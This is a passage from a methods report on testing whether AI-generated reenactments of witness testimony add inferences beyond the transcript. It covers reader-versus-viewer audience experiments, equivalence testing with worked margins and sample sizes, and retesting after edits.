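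When the script is word for word, the claims check mostly concerns what surrounds the speech, which comparing the words with the transcript would miss. For example, a narrator who introduces the witness as "the owner who skipped the inspection" adds a claim, and so does a shot of worn brake pads while she talks.

Small panels are good enough for the emphasis and affect checks, because they only have to weed out bad takes before the larger test.

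### Established methods and new proposals

Every step uses established methods from other fields. Speech engineers compare words, researchers who evaluate summaries compare claims, and speech scientists ask listeners to mark stresses and rate emotions. Psychologists have long given the same statements to different groups in different forms. In *I Told You So!*, for example, participants judged whether statements were true after reading a transcript, hearing the audio or watching the video.

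The order of the steps, the rules for failure, and the use of the gap between readers and viewers to measure what a film has added are this report's own proposals. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a real reenactment, so it will probably have problems that don't show up in the worked numbers below.

No published standard seems to combine these checks either. The nearest is *Requirements and evaluation methods of non-interactive 2D real-person digital human application systems* (2022), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. It has headings for the accuracy, rhythm and comfort of speech, how well movements fit, the match between sound and picture, and "character fidelity", but none for added claims or what an audience concludes. IEEE's *A Framework for Evaluating the Quality of Digital Humans* (2023) is about realism, covering figures that "look and act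 like actual humans".

A newer ITU standard, published in July 2026, is about customizing digital humans. According to CADE's *ITU publishes framework for customising digital humans*, the standard lists emotions, personality and habits among a figure's features. A standard for reenactments would have to treat these features as claims about a real person that need evidence.

### Measuring an added inference

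For the audience test, the film-maker divides people at random into two groups. One reads the transcript and the other watches the film, and both answer the same questions. An added inference then has a size:

added inference = share of viewers who draw the conclusion − share of readers who draw it

If 30% of transcript readers and 36% of film viewers think the witness was negligent, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care, the film has added six percentage points. If only 20% of viewers think so, the film has shifted opinion in her favour by ten percentage points, which could be just as unfair to the driver.

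The closest established practice is the advertising copy test, in which people look at an advertisement and say what it told them. US regulators use the results to decide whether a literally true advertisement implies something false. Andrews and Maronick (1995) discuss how to choose control advertisements and control questions, drawing on a case about Stouffer Foods. A control question for the brakes film might be "Did the witness say that she had been paid to look after the car?" Neither the transcript nor the film mentions this, so the "yes" answers show how many people are guessing or agreeing with whatever they are asked.

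The audience test checks only whether the film produces a belief more often than the record does. Unlike most copy tests, it does not check whether the belief is false, because it may be unknown whether the witness was negligent.

The people who read the source instead of watching the film should get the full record. That is easy when the record is two sentences long, but if the film condenses a four-hour deposition, readers and viewers could form different impressions because of the cuts. Another group could read the film's script as plain text, which would separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of the performance.

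The viewers should see the film exactly as the public will, including the caption. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned people that a video was fake, they also asked whether the man in it, John Carter, was suitable for a public position such as a job in a tax office. People who had received a specific warning rated him about 1.3 points less suitable, on a seven-point scale, than people who hadn't seen the video. A film-maker who tested the brakes film without its caption and assumed that the caption would remove any false impression could be badly wrong. The ratings also show that a video can affect judgments well beyond its subject, so the film-maker should ask viewers whether the witness was negligent, whether she seems honest, and whether they would trust her.

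Language models are cheaper than human participants and answer at once, but their answers can differ from people's. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* summarizes research by Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), who compared the decisions of commercial AI "mock jurors" with people's decisions in two cases. The AI jurors' answers differed widely from people's, from each other's, and even from one run to the next. Models have improved since then, but a test of what people conclude should use people until someone shows that a model gives the same answers.

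### Questions that the transcript already answers

Research on AI assistants uses a similar comparison between text and sound. *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) tests whether assistants remember how a user sounded. In one of its conversations, a user talks about dropping pottery in practical terms, but speaks slowly and sighs, which suggests disappointment. A question about the user's feelings is useful for this test only if the words alone don't reveal the answer.

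They therefore had a language model try to answer each question from the transcript, without any description of the voice, and rewrote or dropped every question it got right. Such a check is worth making because a language model with no access to the sound scored between 38% and 51% on three tests meant to measure listening, according to *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026).

The audience test uses the same comparison, but Pahwa and colleagues kept the questions that people need the voice to answer, whereas the film-maker wants the voice to change no answers. If the voice does change an answer, it has added an inference.

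A transcript-only audit is still a good way to sort questions before the test. The film-maker can ask a few people to answer from the testimony alone:

| Question | Answers from the transcript | Use in the audience test |
|---|---|---|
| Did she say that she told him the brakes were safe? | Nearly everyone says no | Checks that people paid attention and that the film hasn't blurred a plain statement |
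| Was she negligent? | People disagree | Most likely to reveal an added inference |
| Is she hiding something? | People disagree, or say they can't tell | Most likely to reveal an added inference |

Pahwa and colleagues dropped the questions that text could answer, but the film-maker should keep one or two. If 2% of readers but 15% of viewers wrongly answer the question about what she told the driver, the film has obscured the testimony. Sound can take information away. In *SEABED* (2026), a set of listening tests for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better overall with recordings than with transcripts, but it scored 23 points higher with clean transcripts on one task where the dialect was hard to follow.

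The audit used only one language model, and others could still answer some of the questions from the text. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 got 17% right from the transcript alone. It got 56% right from the same transcript when its instructions reminded it to consider how things were said as well as what was said, presumably because the reminder led it to think harder about feelings that the words hinted at. People may well respond the same way, so both groups in the audience test need identically worded instructions. If only the viewers were asked to "consider how she sounded", part of the gap between the groups would come from the instruction.

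Pahwa and colleagues also gave models random emotion labels unrelated to the voice. Accuracy still rose, from 16% to 22% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 10% to 15% for GPT-5.5. Adding something to the text can therefore change an answer even if the addition is uninformative, so a difference between readers' and viewers' answers doesn't by itself show that the generated performance was at fault.

### A third group that hears a human reader

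A third group can separate the effect of hearing the words from the effect of generating the voice and face. These people watch a person read the same answers in his or her own voice, introduced as a reader, much as a lawyer's colleague reads a deposition to a jury. The gap between viewers and transcript readers then has two parts:

viewers − readers = (human-reader group − readers) + (viewers − human-reader group)

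Here are two possible results, as the percentage of each group that thinks the witness was negligent:

| | Read the transcript | Watched a human reader | Watched the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 30% | 35% | 36% |
| Result B | 30% | 31% | 36% |

In result A, five of the six points come from hearing the testimony at all, so a better clone would hardly help, and the film-maker might show the sentence about checking the brakes as text. In result B, five of the six points come from the generated performance, such as the clone's timing or the facial expression, so a new take could solve the problem.

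Result A only shows where to look for a remedy. The film is still at fault, because more viewers than readers drew the conclusion.

The third group needs more than one reader, because a single reader with a stern voice could shift its responses. Four readers, each heard by a quarter of the group, would even this out. When Peng and colleagues compared recordings with synthetic readings, they similarly had software read every transcript in both a female and a male voice, and averaged the results.

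They also ran a second comparison, which measured how much a model improved when it had the recording as well as the transcript. The comparison with synthetic readings is also affected by the difference between synthetic and natural speech, and the second is affected by how a model combines text with sound, so the researchers relied on results that both showed. The film-maker could also add a group that reads the transcript and then watches the film. If those people still judge the witness as the other viewers do, printing the testimony on the screen probably won't undo the effect.

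When the film has a generated face as well as a cloned voice, the film-maker may need to test them separately. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Seeing Believing?* with a seven-minute educational video about viruses. The 365 participants whose answers counted saw either the original recording or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. The synthetic versions made the message seem slightly less credible, but people learned about as much from them. The study used 2023 software, so newer deepfakes may have different effects. Even a small loss of credibility would matter for the brakes film, because a flaw in the animation could lead viewers to doubt the witness. No recording of her exists to serve as a baseline, so the human reader is the closest substitute.

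### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose 200 people read the transcript and 200 watch the film. Sixty readers (30%) and 72 viewers (36%) think the witness was negligent. By a standard significance test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the film had no effect. The usual convention requires fewer than one time in 20, so the difference is not significant.

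A non-significant result doesn't show that the reenactment added nothing. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can occur either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study is too small or too noisy to detect one. If the film raised the figure from 30% to 36%, a test with 200 people in each group would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

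Using significance as the pass mark would also give a film-maker who wanted a pass a strong reason to recruit as few people as possible. With 20 people in each group, the same real effect would be significant only about 7% of the time.

Groups of 20 can still catch gross faults, such as a sobbing take, but they can't show that a fault is absent. In the earlier example, four of 20 readers and six of 20 listeners to an even reading thought the witness was grief-stricken. The true share among listeners could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points lower than among readers to 32 points higher.

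### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The film-maker first sets a margin, the largest gap that everyone agrees to ignore. The starting assumption is that the film changes people's conclusions by at least that much, and the film passes only if the data contradict this assumption. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the data rule out a gap that large above zero and below zero.

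In practice this comes down to calculating an interval of plausible gaps and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. If p₁ is the share of readers and p₂ the share of viewers who draw the conclusion, with n people in each group:

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

90% interval = (p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × standard error

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the interval here should be 90%, rather than the 95% many people expect, because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.

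With 200 people in each group, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the interval extends 7.7 points on either side of the observed gap of six. Suppose the margin is ten points:

| People in each group | Readers | Viewers | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Inside the ten-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 36% | About −2 to +14 points | No | No |
| 800 | 30% | 36% | About +2 to +10 points | Yes | Yes, barely |

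The smaller test is inconclusive. The film may have no effect, or it may lead 14 more viewers in every 100 to think the witness negligent. The larger test passes narrowly, because the top of its interval is 9.9 points before rounding. It also shows that the film has an effect, because a six-point gap between groups of 800 would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

A difference can be both real and inside the margin because one test checks whether it differs from zero and the other checks whether it is smaller than the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example about people's moods in which a difference of 0.32 points, with a margin of half a point, was inconclusive with 15 people in each group. With 200 in each group, the same difference was both significant and inside the margin. In a real listening test in *Direct Preference Density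 Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), one system scored 0.115 points higher than another on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229 and a margin of 0.25. The researchers called the two statistically equivalent, which is correct by their rule, but a reader who saw only that phrase would not know that the interval was entirely above zero.

The film-maker who gets the larger result should therefore publish the gap rather than claim, inaccurately, that the film adds nothing. An accurate statement would be "The film led about six more people in every hundred to think the witness negligent, and the test ruled out an increase of ten or more."

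Even a harmless film will often fail a small test. If exactly 30% of both groups would think the witness negligent, a test with 200 people in each would place the whole interval inside ten points only about 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, a film with no effect needs groups of this size:

| Margin | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 360 |
| 5 points | About 1,440 |
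| 3 points | About 4,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. Asking more questions also makes passing harder if the film has to meet the margin on all of them. With ten unrelated questions and 360 people in each group, a film with no effect would have an 80% chance of passing each question but only about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰). With 800 in each group, the chance of passing all ten is about 94%, assuming about 30% of people say yes to each question.

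Most productions can afford groups of 800. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, each participant received £1.05 for an experiment of about seven minutes. At that rate, three groups of 800 would cost £2,520 before the recruiting website's fees.

### Who sets the margin

The film-maker benefits from a wide margin and so shouldn't choose the margin alone. The witness, or her family, has most to lose if viewers think her negligent, and the driver has most to lose if they excuse her too readily. A broadcaster could consult both sides and then decide, or a judge could if the film is meant for court. If nobody outside the production will help, the film-maker should at least write down the margin and the reasons for it before anyone sees the results.

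It is easy to neglect setting the threshold before seeing the results. Riesthuis reviewed psychology studies that tested results against a smallest effect worth caring about, and found that many did not justify the size well. Some researchers chose it after collecting the data, and in other studies the timing was unclear. With the larger result above, a film-maker who looked at the data first could choose a threshold of ten points and pass, while one who had committed to eight would have failed.

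Tomek and colleagues mention that regulators accept a generic drug as equivalent when the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Reenactments have no such fixed threshold. The closest standard is in US advertising law, which deliberately sets no number. Under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over false advertising, a plaintiff who claims an advertisement implies something false must show that "a not insubstantial number of consumers" hold the false belief, according to *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*.

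A ten-point margin is convenient for a worked example but hard to defend for a question about negligence. If a million people watched the film, a ten-point gap would mean that 100,000 more people blamed the witness than if they had read her words instead. A three-point margin seems more reasonable for a question about blame, while ten might be acceptable for whether she seems tired. Audience size and harm to the person both matter, so questions in the same test can have different margins.

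Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a fixed margin is usually the wrong choice because hardly anyone can justify one. They propose reporting the smallest margin the data support and letting each decision-maker judge whether it is small enough. In the example, this would be "less than 14 points" for the smaller test and "less than 10 points" for the larger. The witness's family could then reject a film that a broadcaster would accept, based on the same result.

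Critics object that a margin taken from the data is too easy to meet. Koobs and Koning quote one who pointed out that a repeat of the same experiment would meet it only half the time. A test with a fixed margin has the same weakness when the result only just passes or fails. If the film's true effect is six points, a second test with 800 people in each group would pass with a ten-point margin only about 52% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) offers a sensible compromise by reporting margins calculated from its data as limits on how large an effect could be, without declaring anything equivalent.

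The film-maker can use a margin fixed in advance to decide whether to release the reenactment, and can publish the limit in the report so that people with stricter standards can apply them.

### Conclusions nobody thought to ask about

The test can only measure answers to its questions, and the makers will tend to ask about what they meant the film to convey. Suppose the witness's voice was cloned from a voicemail in which she spoke with a strong regional accent that she used only with her family. Viewers might decide that she had little education, and a questionnaire about negligence and remorse would not reveal that.

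Surveys in advertising disputes partly solve this by starting with an open question. IMS's *False or Deceptive Advertising Surveys* describes a "funnel and filter" approach, which begins with people's overall impression and then narrows to particular points. For the brakes film, both groups could first write two or three sentences about what sort of person the witness seems to be. Someone who doesn't know which group wrote which answers could then sort them by topic. If 40 viewers and three readers mention her schooling, the film-maker has found an added inference that wasn't on the list. A new test should then ask about it directly, because among dozens of topics a few will differ by chance.

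*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* dropped open questions from its second experiment because rating scales alone had given comparable results. This was reasonable, since the researchers already knew that they wanted to measure guilt. The film-maker needs open answers because they don't know in advance what to measure.

Open questions will still miss rare impressions. If one viewer in 100 would draw a particular conclusion, a group of 200 has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including no such viewer, and people who do draw it may not write it down. It is worth showing the film beforehand to a few people who know things the makers don't, such as someone from the witness's town, a lawyer for the other side, or a relative.

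Averages can also hide an effect. If the film makes older viewers ten percentage points more likely to blame the witness and younger viewers ten points less likely, and the groups are the same size, the overall gap is zero. A film-maker who suspects such a split has to name the subgroups in advance and recruit enough people in each.

### Testing again after any change

A passed check applies only to the finished file that was checked, because repeated runs of a speech generator vary naturally in prosody (*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, 2026). *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS* (2025) compared how differently such runs sounded. It gave seven generators the same text and voice sample five times, changing only the random starting number, and kept the sets in which every version had the right words. If an editor regenerates "I wish I had checked them"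 to remove a click, the new take may pass the word check again but sound bitter.

| Change to the film | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| A word of the script | 2 to 6 |
| A new take with the same words | The audio part of 2, then 4 to 6 |
| New facial animation with the same audio | 5 and 6 |
| Different narration, captions or label | 3 and 6 |
| Added music | 5 and 6 |

The film-maker should finish editing before running the large test, because repeating it after every small edit would be wasteful. A change to the label needs a new test because a label can confuse people. When the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, tested disclosures in food advertisements, the wording of one confused many respondents, and the agency evaluated another version in a follow-up test.

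Each new version needs comparing with the transcript, not with the last version that passed. Suppose each revision adds four percentage points to the share of people who think the witness negligent. Each change looks harmless beside the previous version, but after five revisions the share is 20 points higher than it would be from the transcript alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its findings don't rule out a slow build-up of small effects over repeated rounds of generation.

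Repeated testing also tempts film-makers to keep generating takes until one passes. A film whose true effect equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the film-maker tested ten such versions, at least one would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The film-maker should use the small panels to choose among takes, run the large test once on the chosen film, and report how many versions it was run on. If the film fails and a revised version then passes, a second pass with new participants would make luck a much less likely explanation.
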